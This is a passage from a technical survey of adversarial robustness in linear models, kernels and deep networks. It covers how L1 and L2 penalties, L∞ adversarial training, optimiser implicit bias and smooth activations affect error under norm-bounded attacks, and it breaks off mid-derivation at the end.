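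A squared penalty fails in high dimensions for a reason unrelated to the attack. Under an L2 attack, the adversarial loss depends only on the training predictions and the length of the weight vector. This remains true with a squared penalty, so the best weight vector is still a weighted sum of the training inputs. With 20 examples and 1,000 uncorrelated features, such sums can capture on average only 2% of the squared length of θ₀. With an L1 penalty, the best weight vector need not be such a sum, and the penalty can pick out the relevant features if there are few of them.

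The reason to use an L1 penalty against L2 attacks is sparsity. Against L∞ attacks, the penalty also limits how far the attacker can move the prediction, because the L1 norm of the weights determines that distance.

Tsilivis, Frank and colleagues (2024), in *The Price of Implicit Bias in Adversarially Robust Generalization*, combine the two considerations for linear classifiers under L∞ attacks. They assume that some linear rule w classifies every input correctly even under attack. Up to constant factors, their bounds on a trained classifier's error under attack are

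- ‖w‖₁ (largest input value · √(2 ln 2d) + ε)/√n if training keeps the L1 norm small
- ‖w‖₂ (length of the longest input + ε√d)/√n if it keeps the L2 norm small

The table evaluates the numerators for d = 1,000, with every non-zero weight and input value equal to 1 in size.

| Non-zero true weights | Non-zero values per input | Small L1 norm | Small L2 norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 39 + 10ε | 100 + 100ε |
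| 10 | 10 | 39 + 10ε | 10 + 100ε |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 3,899 + 1,000ε | 1,000 + 1,000ε |
| 1,000 | 10 | 3,899 + 1,000ε | 100 + 1,000ε |

With sparse weights and dense inputs, the L1 norm gives a smaller bound than the L2 norm at every attack strength. If the inputs are sparse too, the L2 bound is smaller on clean data, but the L1 bound becomes smaller once ε reaches a few tenths. With dense weights and sparse inputs, the L2 bound is smaller at every attack strength, so the L1 norm is not always the right one to penalise, even though it is the dual of the L∞ norm that defines the attack.

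These are upper bounds, so they can rank methods wrongly. With dense weights and dense inputs, the bounds slightly favour the L2 norm, but in simulations the methods that encourage a small L1 norm did much better under attack.

### How the best penalty changes with attack strength

Exact error formulas avoid this problem but require stronger assumptions. *On the Geometry of Regularization in Adversarial Training* (Vilucchio, Tsilivis and colleagues, 2024) derives them for linear classifiers with uncorrelated Gaussian inputs, in the limit where n and d grow in proportion. A random linear rule sets the labels. Training minimises the adversarial logistic loss plus λ times the sum of |wᵢ|^p, where p = 1 gives the L1 penalty and p = 2 the squared penalty. The comparisons below use noiseless labels and the best λ for each penalty.

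Under L∞ attacks, the L1 penalty beat the squared penalty when the attack was strong and there were few examples relative to inputs. With as many examples as inputs, the best p moved smoothly from 2 (the squared penalty) towards 1 (the L1 penalty) as the attack grew stronger, and at intermediate strengths a value in between beat both. The squared penalty was best without an attack, which suggests that the true weights were dense. If so, the L1 penalty helped by limiting the attack's effect rather than by exploiting sparsity.

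Vilucchio and colleagues split the error under attack into two parts to see where the advantage comes from. These are the clean error and the boundary error, which is the share of examples the model classifies correctly before the attack but wrongly after it. As the ratio of training examples to input dimensions went to zero, the boundary error vanished under the L1 penalty but not under the other penalties they tried.

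At a given attack strength, the share of predictions an L∞ attacker can flip depends on ‖w‖₁/‖w‖₂. This ratio is 1 for a model with one non-zero weight, √d for a model with d equal weights, and about 0.8√d for a model with Gaussian weights. The theory measures attack strength in units of 1/√d. At a strength of 0.2/√d, the attacker can flip a Gaussian-weight model's prediction on 13% of inputs. At the same strength, the share is close to zero for a model that uses only a few of many input features.

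However, with very few examples, the model learns little under any penalty. The clean error approaches 50%, so under attack a model with Gaussian weights is wrong on about 56% of inputs and a very sparse model on about 50%. The L1 penalty still lowers the error under attack, but the predictions are little better than guesses. The penalty is more useful at moderate ratios, where the model has learned something.

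The principle of matching the penalty to the attack also held for other shapes of attack. For attacks limited in the L2 or L3/2 norm, the best p approached that of the dual norm as the attack grew stronger. Vilucchio and colleagues also studied an attack on two equal groups of inputs, in which squared changes to the second group count 2.5 times as much towards the attack's limit. Penalising the squared weights of the first group 2.5 times as heavily as those of the second gave lower error under attack than penalising both groups equally, and the advantage grew with ε.

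### The optimiser's own bias

Training can favour models with a small norm even without an explicit penalty. When many models classify the training set perfectly, the optimiser determines which of them it finds. Researchers call the optimiser's preference implicit bias.

Tsilivis and colleagues study steepest descent, a family of methods that take whichever step of a given length lowers the loss fastest. Measuring length with the L2 norm gives gradient descent, and measuring it with the L1 norm gives coordinate descent, which changes only the weight with the largest gradient at each step. Their Theorem 4.3 applies if some linear model classifies every attacked training example correctly. With an exponential loss and very small steps, the weights then converge in direction to the robust solution that is smallest in the norm used to measure the steps.

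Gradient descent therefore acts like a hidden L2 penalty. Suppose the only training example is x = (2, 1) with label +1. Without an attack, the weight vector with the smallest L2 norm that gives a margin of 1 is (0.4, 0.2), and the one with the smallest L1 norm is (0.5, 0). An L∞ attacker can move the first model's prediction 20% further than the second's.

Adversarial training partly corrects this. Under an L∞ attack with ε = 0.5, the L2 solution becomes (0.6, 0.2) and the L1 solution becomes (0.67, 0), so the second input gets a smaller share of the weight. From ε = 1, the two solutions are identical. In general, gradient descent on attacked data minimises a mixture of the L2 norm and the dual norm, and the dual norm's share grows with ε. At the largest attack that any linear model can withstand on the training set, the choice of optimiser makes no difference.

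Tsilivis and colleagues trained linear classifiers on artificial data with L∞ attacks below this limit. With dense true weights and dense inputs, gradient descent and coordinate descent generalised about equally well without an attack. Under attack, coordinate descent's generalisation gap was more than 20 percentage points smaller when there were few training examples. With only four relevant inputs, coordinate descent was already better on clean data, and its lead was larger under attacks at a quarter of the maximum strength. It did not beat gradient descent when the true weights were dense and the inputs very sparse, which is what the bounds suggest.

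The architecture can also change the bias. A diagonal linear network replaces each weight wᵢ with aᵢ² − bᵢ² and trains aᵢ and bᵢ. It can represent the same functions as a linear model, but the smallest value of aᵢ² + bᵢ² that produces a given wᵢ is |wᵢ|. A small L2 norm in the trained parameters therefore corresponds to a small L1 norm in the weights. Gradient descent generalised much better under attack on this network than on the ordinary linear model. The proof shows only that gradient descent on the diagonal network approaches a stationary point of the L1 problem, which may not be the minimum.

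The pattern is less clear in nonlinear networks. Tsilivis and colleagues compared gradient descent with sign descent, which moves every weight by the same amount. They trained networks with one hidden layer to tell handwritten twos from sevens under an L∞ attack of 0.2. Both methods reached 100% training accuracy under attack, but sign descent did an average of 4.1 points better on test images over three runs and avoided robust overfitting. In convolutional networks, gradient descent did better.

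The linear theory does not explain the success of sign descent, because in a linear model sign descent favours weights of equal size, which are poorly suited to resisting an L∞ attack. The experiments still show that the optimiser can affect robustness even when the training accuracy is the same.

### Dense truth, correlated inputs and strong attacks

If all 1,000 true weights are non-zero, bringing √(s log d/n) down to 0.1 takes about 690,000 examples, compared with 6,908 if only 10 are non-zero. Xing and colleagues note that the penalised method remains consistent for dense models if d log d/n tends to zero, but λ then needs careful tuning to give any improvement. For dense models, an L1 penalty does little against L2 attacks, which give no reason to prefer a small L1 norm. No other method can fully close the gap between dense and sparse problems. In the lower bounds of Xing, Zhang and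 Cheng, the part of the squared error due to label noise is of order dσ²/n for dense weights and s(1 + log(d/s))σ²/n for sparse ones. For d = 1,000 and s = 10, these are 1,000σ²/n and 56σ²/n.

Correlated inputs can turn a sparse problem into a much denser one. If each of 10 relevant inputs is correlated with 20 irrelevant ones, the most robust model under an L2 attack will generally use 210 inputs. Theorem 9 does not cover this case, but if its rate still applied, reaching 0.1 would take about 145,000 examples.

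Xing, Zhang and Cheng avoid the problem by separating estimation from robustness. They use the ordinary lasso to estimate θ₀ and a separate method to estimate Σ, then put both estimates into the formula for θ°. The final model need not be sparse. They prove that it is consistent if θ₀ is sparse and the correlations between inputs fade with distance in a known ordering, such as time.

This can work because the lasso can still find the relevant inputs under some correlations that make θ° dense. A standard condition for this is mutual incoherence, which requires that in a linear regression of each irrelevant input on the relevant ones, the absolute values of the coefficients sum to less than 1. The pair with correlation 0.8 meets this condition, so the lasso can recover the second input's true weight of zero, even though the most robust model uses that input.

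The two-stage method needs clean training data. *A Theoretical Study of The Effects of Adversarial Attacks on Sparse Regression* (Maurya and Honorio, 2022) analyses the ordinary lasso when an attacker has altered the training inputs. Its guarantee for finding the s relevant inputs among d requires on the order of s² log d examples, compared with s log d for clean inputs. For s = 10 and d = 1,000, that is 691 instead of 69, ignoring constants. The attacker can increase the number of examples needed by altering only irrelevant inputs.

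Under strong L2 attacks, there is little robust generalisation for an L1 penalty to restore. When Σ = I, the null-model threshold is at most 1.25, only 4% of the length of a typical example with 1,000 inputs.

The penalty lowers this threshold further, because it also favours zero weights. In the simulation's data model, the λ of 0.33 calculated above for 6,908 examples lowers the threshold from 1.195 to about 1. At a strength of about 1, even the best linear model has an adversarial risk only 5% below the null model's.

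## Does training against L∞ attacks already act as an L1 penalty?

Under an L∞ attack, the adversarial loss of a linear model contains the L1 norm of the weights even without an added penalty, and training often sets weights exactly to zero, as the lasso does. But the strength of this built-in penalty depends on how well the model fits the data, and a defender cannot freely choose the attack size ε.

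### The three terms of the loss

Let rᵢ be the residuals of a linear model on the n training examples and m their mean absolute value. Xie and Huo (2024), in *High-dimensional (Group) Adversarial Training in Linear Regression*, expand the average of (|rᵢ| + ε‖θ‖₁)² into

average of rᵢ² + 2εm‖θ‖₁ + ε²‖θ‖₁²

The first term is the ordinary squared error. The middle term looks like a lasso penalty with λ = 2εm, and the last term is small when ε is small. If m stayed constant, the solution would be the same as that of a lasso with λ = 2ε(m + ε‖θ‖₁), which is the rate at which the last two terms together grow with the L1 norm.

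A data set with four examples shows how L∞ training resembles the lasso and how it differs. The inputs (x₁, x₂) are the four combinations of +1 and −1, and the labels are 2x₁ + 0.2x₂ + u·x₁x₂. No linear model can fit the u·x₁x₂ term, so it acts as noise of size u. Least squares gives the weights (2, 0.2) for every u. The table compares L∞ training at ε = 0.2 with a lasso at a fixed λ of 0.54.

| Noise size u | Weights from L∞ training | Lasso penalty that gives the same weights | Weights from the lasso with λ = 0.54 |
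|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (2, 0.2) | 0 | (1.73, 0) |
| 1 | (1.73, 0) | 0.54 | (1.73, 0) |
| 2 | (1.54, 0) | 0.92 | (1.73, 0) |

At u = 1 the mean absolute residual is 1, so the middle term contributes 0.40 to the equivalent penalty and the last term contributes 0.14. L∞ training and the lasso both give the second input zero weight. When the noise doubles, L∞ training penalises the weights more, but the lasso weights stay the same. Without noise, the kink at the exact fit again keeps the weights at their true values.

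The penalty is coupled to the residuals because the loss squares the error. If the loss is the absolute error instead, the average adversarial loss is m + ε‖θ‖₁, where m is the mean absolute residual and the second term is an ordinary L1 penalty with λ = ε. *Characterization of the equivalence of robustification and regularization* (2014) gives this equivalence and a similar one for regression that minimises the largest error.

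### The square-root lasso

The link between L1 penalties and worst-case perturbations is older than adversarial training. Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008), in *Robust Regression and Lasso*, let an attacker alter the whole training matrix X, in which each row is an example and each column an input. The attacker may change each column by a vector of L2 length at most b. The proof has three steps:

1. If δⱼ is the change to column j, the vector of residuals r becomes r − Σ θⱼδⱼ.
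2. By the triangle inequality, its length is at most ‖r‖₂ + b‖θ‖₁.
3. The attacker reaches this limit by moving every column along the direction of r, with the sign that lengthens the residuals.

Training against this attacker therefore minimises ‖r‖₂ + b‖θ‖₁, an objective now called the square-root lasso. It has the same set of solutions as the ordinary lasso, but at different penalty values.

Ribeiro and colleagues pointed out in 2022 that L∞ adversarial training fits the same framework, but with limits on the rows instead of the columns. With b = ε√n, dividing the square-root lasso objective by √n and squaring it gives the three terms above, except that the root-mean-square residual replaces the mean absolute residual. For Gaussian residuals, the mean absolute value is about 80% of the root mean square, so the two penalties are similar. The attackers differ more. With 100 examples and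 ε = 0.1, the column-wise attacker could change every input of one example by 1 if it left the other examples unchanged, whereas the L∞ attacker can change every example, but by at most 0.1 per input.

*Distributionally robust linear regression through the lens of adversarial training* (Stefansson, Vävinggren and Ribeiro, 2026) connects L∞ adversarial training to the square-root lasso through a family of attackers. Each attacker can set a different L∞ limit tᵢ for each example i, as long as the average of tᵢᵖ is at most εᵖ. The case p = 2 gives the square-root lasso, and p = ∞ gives ordinary L∞ training. Stefansson and colleagues prove error bounds that shrink at the same rates for every p ≥ 2.

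### Where the solutions coincide

Ribeiro et al. (2023) prove that L∞ training gives exactly a lasso solution if the labels are positive, the inputs average zero and the weights are small enough to keep every residual positive. The mean absolute residual then equals the average label, which does not depend on the weights. The result applies to a model without an intercept, and its drawback is that the penalty depends on the average label instead of the noise. Centring the labels first avoids this, but makes the equivalence only approximate.

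Using data on 442 diabetes patients with ten input variables, Ribeiro and colleagues traced how each weight changed as the penalty or attack strength varied. The curves for L∞ training and the lasso were almost indistinguishable. L2 training resembled ridge regression, except that all its weights dropped abruptly to zero at an attack strength ε of about 0.3, while ridge's shrank gradually.

### Interpolation at small attack strengths

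The built-in penalty weakens as the model fits better. When a model interpolates, m is zero and only ε²‖θ‖₁² remains, which favours the interpolating weights with the smallest L1 norm.

A single example with input 1 and label 1 shows when training settles there. For a weight w between 0 and 1, the square root of the adversarial loss is 1 − w + εw. This falls with w if ε is below 1 and rises if ε is above 1, so the best weight jumps from 1 to 0 as ε passes 1. In general, Ribeiro and colleagues prove that the interpolating weights with the smallest L1 norm minimise the adversarial training loss if and only if ε is at most

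ε̄ = 1/(n · max |αᵢ|)

where αᵢ is the rate at which the smallest possible L1 norm changes with the label yᵢ. The lasso approaches the same weights only in the limit as λ goes to zero. On synthetic data with 60 examples and 200 inputs, the training error of L∞ training dropped abruptly to zero at the predicted threshold.

For the earlier simulation with 20 examples and 1,000 inputs, a general lower bound puts the threshold ε̄ at about 0.04 or higher. Below ε̄, L∞ training still minimises an L1 norm, but it does not limit how closely the model fits noisy labels. Xing and colleagues also note that interpolation harms L∞ training, as it does L2 training, when ε is of order 1/√d and d is much larger than n.

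### An attack strength that does not depend on the noise

At the other extreme, training returns the null model if and only if

ε ≥ (largest value of |Σᵢ xᵢⱼyᵢ| over inputs j) / Σᵢ|yᵢ|

Multiplying all labels by ten leaves this ratio unchanged. Ribeiro and colleagues use it to choose ε without knowing the noise level. They draw random labels independent of the inputs and set ε in proportion to the value at which training on those labels would make every coefficient zero. For 1,000 input features, each with variance 1, that value is roughly 0.49 with 100 examples and 0.049 with 10,000.

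The supporting theorem requires ε to be more than three times the same ratio computed for the true noise e = (e₁, …, eₙ). The average squared difference between the model's predictions and the true linear function, measured on the clean training inputs, is then at most

8ε‖θ₀‖₁ (‖e‖₁/n + 10ε‖θ₀‖₁)

The corresponding bound for the lasso is 8λ‖θ₀‖₁, but its λ has to be proportional to the noise level σ. Both bounds shrink as σ√(log d/n) for Gaussian noise and large n.

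The L∞ bound is weaker than the lasso bound at moderate sample sizes, because the second part of the L∞ bound does not shrink with the noise. With 1,000 inputs, of which ten have weight 1, and noise variance 1, the null model's error is 10. The lasso bound falls below that at about 8,800 examples, whereas the L∞ bound does so only at about 215,000. Both bounds are loose, so this does not imply that L∞ training performs worse in practice.

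Experiments suggest that L∞ training performs about as well as an L1 penalty. Ribeiro, Schön and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Optimization Algorithms for Linear Adversarial Training*, predicted a trait of 504 wheat lines from their genomes. L∞ training with the default ε explained 35% of the variance (27–46% over resampled data), and the lasso with a cross-validated penalty explained 38% (27–41%). In their 2023 experiments on a smaller set of 1,000 genetic markers, both methods, when optimally tuned, clearly beat the interpolating weights with the smallest L1 norm, but the advantage faded as the number of markers grew.

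The 2024 paper also gives faster methods for L∞ training, which is slow because the loss has kinks. For logistic regression, it replaces the attack term ε‖θ‖₁ with an extra variable t that must be at least as large. The loss is then smooth in θ and t together, and an exact projection step handles the kinks, which now lie on the boundary of the permitted region. After k steps, the guaranteed error falls as 1/k, compared with 1/√k for ordinary gradient descent on attacked examples. For squared loss, the paper's solver repeatedly fits a reweighted ridge regression. It finished the wheat problem in under five minutes, while a general convex solver had not converged after a day.

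### Faster rates for sparse models

Xie and Huo improve the rate from 1/√n to 1/n when only s of the d true weights are non-zero. They assume more input features than training examples, Gaussian noise and the restricted eigenvalue condition from the lasso analysis. With ε proportional to √(log d/n), the squared prediction error on clean training inputs is then of order s log d/n. Apart from the logarithmic factor, no method can achieve a better worst-case rate over all sparse models.

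The bound's constants are very large. In the case with ten weights of 1 among 1,000 inputs, the bound is still above 43,000 at 1,000 examples, the most the setting allows, while the null model's error is 10. The rate is more realistic, since the measured error fell roughly as 1/n in simulations with 500 inputs, eight of them relevant, and 50 to 400 examples.

Xie and Huo also group the inputs and limit the L2 length of the attack within each group. In the simulation, the eight relevant inputs filled two of 125 groups. The group version of s log d is the number of inputs in relevant groups plus the number of relevant groups times the logarithm of the total number of groups. Using it in place of s log d lowers the figure from 50 to 18. The grouped attack also gave lower errors in the experiment.

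### How fast ε should shrink

Xie and Huo (2025), in *Asymptotic Behavior of Adversarial Training Estimator under ℓ∞-Perturbation*, keep the number of inputs fixed and let ε = η/n^γ as the data grow. Three cases arise:

- If γ > 1/2, the attack becomes negligible and the weights behave as in ordinary training, with no tendency to be exactly zero.
- If γ = 1/2, the error still shrinks as 1/√n, and the weight of an irrelevant input is exactly zero with positive probability.
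- If γ < 1/2, the bias caused by the attack dominates, and the error shrinks only as 1/n^γ.

Xie and Huo therefore recommend γ = 1/2. Under Lp attacks with p between 1 and infinity, none of these rates produces exact zeros.

Linear regression with uncorrelated inputs of variance 1 illustrates the case γ = 1/2. An irrelevant weight stays at zero if the sampling noise in its gradient, which has standard deviation σ/√n, is smaller in magnitude than the penalty's gradient, about 0.8εσ. With ε = 1/√n, this happens 58% of the time for a single weight. Seven irrelevant weights all stay at zero only 2% of the time, but tripling ε raises this to 89%. Each relevant weight shrinks by about 0.8εσ, so at ε = 1/√n the bias is about 0.8 standard errors, however large the data set is.

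Training can also recover sparsity when ε shrinks more slowly than 1/√n. With uncorrelated inputs and ε = 1/n^(1/3), the penalty's pull exceeds the sampling noise by a growing factor, and training removes all irrelevant inputs with probability tending to 1. Xie and Huo argue that slower shrinkage cannot recover sparsity because the limit of the rescaled weights is then not random, but such a limit can still be exactly zero. The example also contradicts their Proposition 4.7, which says that L∞ training cannot select the right inputs consistently at any γ > 0. The case for γ = 1/2 is instead that it combines some exact zeros with an error of order 1/√n.

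The paper proposes adaptive adversarial training to remedy imperfect selection. This method first fits the model without an attack, then trains it against an attacker who can change each input j by up to ε divided by the absolute value of that input's fitted weight. Inputs with small fitted weights face a much stronger attack, which pushes their weights to zero. For γ between 1/2 and 1, the method selects the right inputs with probability tending to 1 and has no bias in the limit.

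The table shows the L2 distance between the trained and true weights in two simulations with ten inputs. Xie and Huo appear to have used one simulated data set for each model, so small differences mean little.

| Choice of ε | Linear regression, 1,000 examples | Logistic regression, 10,000 examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1/n^(1/3) | 0.242 | 0.092 |
| 1/√n | 0.050 | 0.032 |
| 1/n | 0.030 | 0.082 |
| Adaptive, 1/n^(2/3) | 0.025 | 0.014 |

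In linear regression, training against a very weak attack (ε = 1/n) gave more accurate weights than training with ε = 1/√n, so the best rate for identifying which weights are zero is not necessarily the best for estimating the weights.

The 1/√n scaling also appears in other problems. *Adversarially Perturbed Precision Matrix Estimation* (2026) needs this scaling to recover the zeros of an inverse covariance matrix. *A Robust Optimization Approach to Sparse Principal Component Analysis* (2026) also sets ε proportional to 1/√n, but one term in its error bound does not vanish as n grows.

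### Kernels

*Kernel Learning with Adversarial Features* (Ribeiro, Vävinggren et al., 2025) extends the approach to nonlinear models. A kernel method fits a function f that is linear in a large, possibly infinite, set of features computed from the inputs. The attacker perturbs these features directly, so the loss again has a formula, (|y − f(x)| + ε‖f‖)². This also covers any attack on the inputs that moves the features by no more than ε. For instance, with the kernel exp(−‖x − x′‖²) and ε = 0.1, it covers every L2 attack of strength up to 0.07.

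The norm here acts like the L2 norm, so the method resembles ridge regression more than the lasso. However, ε can still be set without knowing the noise level σ. With ε proportional to 1/√n, the bound on the clean error is of order σ‖f*‖/√n, where f* is the true function. Kernel ridge regression matches this bound only if its penalty is tuned to the ratio σ/‖f*‖.

Ribeiro and colleagues say that ε can shrink when the aim is accuracy on clean data, but that a defence against a fixed threat usually needs a fixed ε. Their results on a data set about abalone, a shellfish, show the difference. The table gives R², the share of variance explained, which is negative when a model does worse than always predicting the mean.

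| Training | No attack | L2 attack, 0.1 | L∞ attack, 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel ridge, cross-validated | 0.57 | 0.26 | −0.16 |
| Feature attack, ε proportional to 1/√n | 0.57 | 0.39 | 0.13 |
| Feature attack, ε = 0.01 | 0.56 | 0.40 | 0.18 |
| Feature attack, ε = 0.1 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 0.30 |

Training with the shrinking attack improved robustness without reducing clean accuracy. The model trained with a fixed ε of 0.1 explained more than twice as much variance under the L∞ attack, but its clean R² was a third lower.

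### What a fixed attack strength does to the weights

For linear regression on Gaussian data, the effect of a fixed ε has an exact description. Write q for the standard deviation of the residual and c for 0.798, as before. If the labels are noisy, setting the gradient of the L∞ adversarial risk to zero gives the same equation as a lasso with unlimited data and the penalty

λ = 2(cεq + ε²‖θ‖₁) / (1 + cε‖θ‖₁/q)

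The most robust model under L∞ attack is therefore a lasso solution, just as the most robust model under L2 attack is a ridge solution. Unlike in ordinary use of the lasso, this λ does not go to zero as the amount of data grows.

This also affects whether the most robust model is sparse. In the earlier example of two inputs with correlation 0.8 and true weights (1, 0), the most robust model under an L2 attack of strength 0.5 has weights (0.40, 0.24). Under an L∞ attack of the same strength, it has weights (0.52, 0), because splitting weight between the inputs does not reduce the L1 norm.

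The next table again uses uncorrelated inputs, ten true weights of 1 and noise variance 1. Training with a shrinking ε converges to the true weights, so the last column gives the adversarial risk this training ends with.

| Real attack strength ε | Equivalent λ | Each relevant weight in the most robust model | Its clean risk | Its adversarial risk | Adversarial risk of the true weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
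| 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.17 | 1.17 |
| 0.1 | 0.21 | 0.90 | 1.11 | 3.42 | 3.60 |
| 0.3 | 1.22 | 0.39 | 4.70 | 10.15 | 14.79 |

When the attack is very weak, it hardly matters which weights training converges to, but at ε = 0.3 the true weights do worse than the null model, whose risk is 11. The 1/√n and 1/n guarantees bound the trained model's distance from the true linear function on clean inputs, so they do not show that the model resists an attack of fixed strength. But training with a fixed ε permanently biases the weights, as it does under L2 attacks.

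### Combining the two penalties

Xing and colleagues mention in a closing remark that L∞ training overlaps with the lasso, but argue that the two methods serve different purposes and can be combined. In their view, the lasso penalty vanishes as the data grow and does not change which models perform best on clean data, while L∞ training selects the robust ones among those models.

An L1 penalty and L∞ training should behave differently as data accumulate, because a statistician chooses the penalty weight λ to suppress sampling noise, while the threat determines the attack size ε. L∞ training selects among the best clean models only when there are several, as there are below the interpolation threshold. In noisy linear regression with plenty of data there is just one, and L∞ training moves away from it.

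Adding a lasso penalty λ‖θ‖₁ to L∞ training raises the coefficient of ‖θ‖₁ from 2εm to 2εm + λ. On Gaussian data with unlimited examples, the solution is still a lasso solution, but with a larger penalty. If training already uses the real attack strength, the extra shrinkage can only raise the adversarial risk.

An added L1 penalty can help when data is limited, because the attack alone may be too weak to suppress the noise. With 1,000 input features of variance 1, an attack of size 0.1 is strong enough by itself from about 2,400 examples, but an attack of size 0.03 needs about 27,000. When the attack size ε is below the interpolation threshold ε̄, the penalty can also stop the model from fitting the noise exactly. By the argument that gives the threshold, this requires a penalty weight λ greater than 2ε‖θ‖₁(ε̄ − ε), where θ is the interpolating solution.

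The overlap arises with L∞ attacks on linear models. Theorem 9 of Xing and colleagues combines the L1 penalty with an L2 attack, which does not itself favour sparse weights. In a deep network, L∞ training approximately penalises the L1 norm of the loss gradient with respect to the input rather than the L1 norm of the weights, so a separate weight penalty can have more effect.

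## Does smoothness make deep networks more robust?

In deep adversarial training, researchers have smoothed the attack, the network's activation functions, and the loss as a function of the weights. Most of these changes narrow the robust generalisation gap, and some also raise test accuracy under attack, usually by a few percentage points. The reason is harder to identify, because one change can strengthen the training attack, make optimisation easier, make the network a smoother function of its input, or stop the network from fitting the training set so closely.

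### The surrogate attack on CIFAR-10

Xing and colleagues tested their surrogate attack on a 34-layer residual network (ResNet-34) with an L2 attack of strength ε = 3.0. They started ξ at 0.001 and divided it by ten each time they cut the learning rate, after epochs 75 and 90 of 100. The network computed its outputs with ReLU, but the gradient calculations used the slope of Softplus, a smooth approximation of ReLU. Over ten repeats, training with the surrogate attack gave slightly higher test accuracy under attack than training with the exact attack, and much higher clean accuracy. Both advantages remained when training lasted 200 epochs.

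An attack of this size is unusually strong, since experiments on CIFAR-10 normally use an L2 strength of about 0.5. At ε = 3.0, an attacker can shift all 3,072 colour values by almost 14 on the 0 to 255 scale, so the attack includes every perturbation that the standard L∞ limit of 8/255 allows. With the exact attack, the network reached only 33.6% accuracy on clean images and 17.8% under attack, while random guessing would give 10%. Jin and colleagues report 88.8% and 68.8% for a smaller network at the usual L2 strength.

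The surrogate may help here by weakening the attack rather than by smoothing the loss. With ξ = 0.001, the attack keeps 99.5% of its strength on an image whose loss gradient has length 0.01, but only 10% when the length is 0.0001. A network whose output barely depends on its input has small gradients everywhere. The surrogate would make it easier for such a network to start learning, while the exact attack could keep its predictions nearly constant.

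An experiment with a different starting point gives this idea mixed support. When Xing and colleagues first trained on clean images for 50 epochs, the exact attack gave 33.3% accuracy on clean images and 17.3% under attack, so an easier start did not help it. For the surrogate, the appendix lists 10.3% on clean images and 29.8% under attack. These two figures are almost certainly swapped, because an attacker can leave images unchanged, so accuracy under attack should not exceed clean accuracy. If so, the surrogate did worse than the exact attack by 3.6 points on clean images and 7.0 points under attack.

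Another draft of the paper reports a test with a much weaker, single-step L∞ attack of size 2/255. The surrogate raised clean accuracy from 84.6% to 85.6% and lowered accuracy under attack from 76.1% to 74.8%. The draft concludes that the surrogate needs improvement before it is used in practice. Weakening the training attack normally has the same two effects, so training with a slightly weaker exact attack would have been a useful control in both experiments.

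### When two attacks disagree

The adversarial loss has kinks where different perturbations tie for the highest loss, and nobody can list these ties for a deep network. As a rough indicator of ties, Xing and colleagues measured the L2 distance between two perturbations of the same image, each found by a five-step PGD attack from a different random start.

At ε = 0.5 the distance was 0.16 to 0.17, about a third of the attack strength. At ε = 3.0 it rose slowly during training to 1.5, half the attack strength. If both perturbations have the full permitted length, the angle between them is about 19 degrees at ε = 0.5 and 29 degrees at ε = 3.0. Two random directions in so many dimensions would be about 90 degrees apart.

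The attacks therefore agree more than they differ, and they agree less when ε is large. This fits the idea that strong attacks create more ties, but PGD can also end in different places because five steps are too few or because the loss is flat in some directions. Twenty steps gave a similar pattern, so too few steps is a less likely explanation. Flat directions are harder to rule out, because two perturbations can differ along them and still have nearly the same loss.

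### Smooth activations on ImageNet

The slope of ReLU jumps from 0 to 1 when its input crosses zero. In *Smooth Adversarial Training*, Xie, Tan and colleagues (2020) replaced ReLU with functions whose slope changes continuously. This is a weaker condition than stability proofs need, since they require the slope's rate of change to be bounded. The replacement makes the clean loss smoother in both the weights and the inputs, but Xing and colleagues point out that the maximum over attacks can still create kinks.

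Xie and colleagues trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet using single-step L∞ attacks with ε = 4/255, and tested it with 200 steps of PGD. To find out where smoothness helps, they kept ReLU in the network and replaced its slope with that of Softplus only when computing particular gradients.

| Where training used the smooth slope | Clean accuracy (%) | Accuracy under attack (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 68.8 | 33.0 |
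| Computing the attack | 68.3 | 34.5 |
| Updating the weights | 69.4 | 35.8 |
| Both | 68.9 | 36.9 |

Better gradients help the attack produce harder training examples. Using the smooth slope in a single-step attack on an adversarially trained ReLU network lowered its accuracy from 48.7% to 48.0%. More computation can have a similar effect, since a second attack step during training raised robustness by 0.6 points.

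Better weight updates helped more, and extra computation did not give the same benefit. Using the smooth slope reduced the training loss from 2.71 to 2.59. Training for twice as long with ReLU reduced it to 2.62, but accuracy under attack fell by 1.8 points while clean accuracy rose by 2.6 points. The benefit of smoother updates therefore cannot come only from a lower training loss.

Using Softplus in the network itself raised accuracy under attack from 36.9% to 38.7%. SiLU, which multiplies its input by a sigmoid, reached 42.3%, with 69.7% clean accuracy. SiLU's total gain over ReLU was 9.3 points, of which 5.4 appeared only when the network's own function changed. Those 5.4 points could come from a smoother response to the input or from some other feature of the activation's shape.

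One such feature is that SiLU and Softplus respond to negative inputs, whereas ReLU outputs zero. Xie and colleagues tested whether this matters by using a function that is zero for negative inputs and curves gradually upwards for positive ones. The network reached 40.3% accuracy under attack, so most of the gain is possible without a response to negative inputs.

Another test used ELU, which equals x for positive inputs and a(exp(x) − 1) for negative ones. It has no kink at a = 1, but at a = 2 its slope jumps from 2 to 1 at zero. Raising a from 1 to 2 lowered accuracy under attack from 41.1% to 33.2%. The same change lowered accuracy by only 0.5 points for CELU, a variant that stays smooth at every a. This supports the idea that smoothness helps robustness, but at a = 2, ELU also amplifies small negative inputs twice as much as CELU does, which could itself make a network easier to attack.

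A defence can seem robust because it hides useful gradients from the attacker. The SiLU network's accuracy fell from 48.7% against five PGD steps to 42.7% against 50 and 42.3% against 200, so the attack had almost converged. This makes hidden gradients less likely, though the ImageNet tests did not include AutoAttack, a stronger set of attacks.

On CIFAR-10, where Xie and colleagues did use AutoAttack, the results were less consistent. Softplus improved on ReLU by 2.3 points and GELU, another rounded ReLU, by 0.7. SiLU, the best activation on ImageNet, made the network less robust than ReLU did, and so did ELU. Their training errors were 4.1 and 10.6 points higher than ReLU's.

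### Low curvature and a smaller gap

Singla, Singla and colleagues (2021), in *Low Curvature Activations Reduce Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, argue that what matters is how sharply an activation bends. They define its curvature as the largest value of its second derivative. For a network f(x) = w₂ᵀσ(W₁x) with one hidden layer, the matrix of second derivatives with respect to the input is

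W₁ᵀ diag(σ″(W₁x) ⊙ w₂) W₁

where ⊙ multiplies matching entries. If σ″ is small, the network is closer to linear around each input.

Curvature can shorten the perturbation an attacker needs. Suppose an input's score must rise by c to cross the decision boundary, the score's gradient has length g, and the score also curves upwards at rate ν in the gradient's direction. A perturbation of length t then raises the score by gt + νt²/2, so the attacker needs

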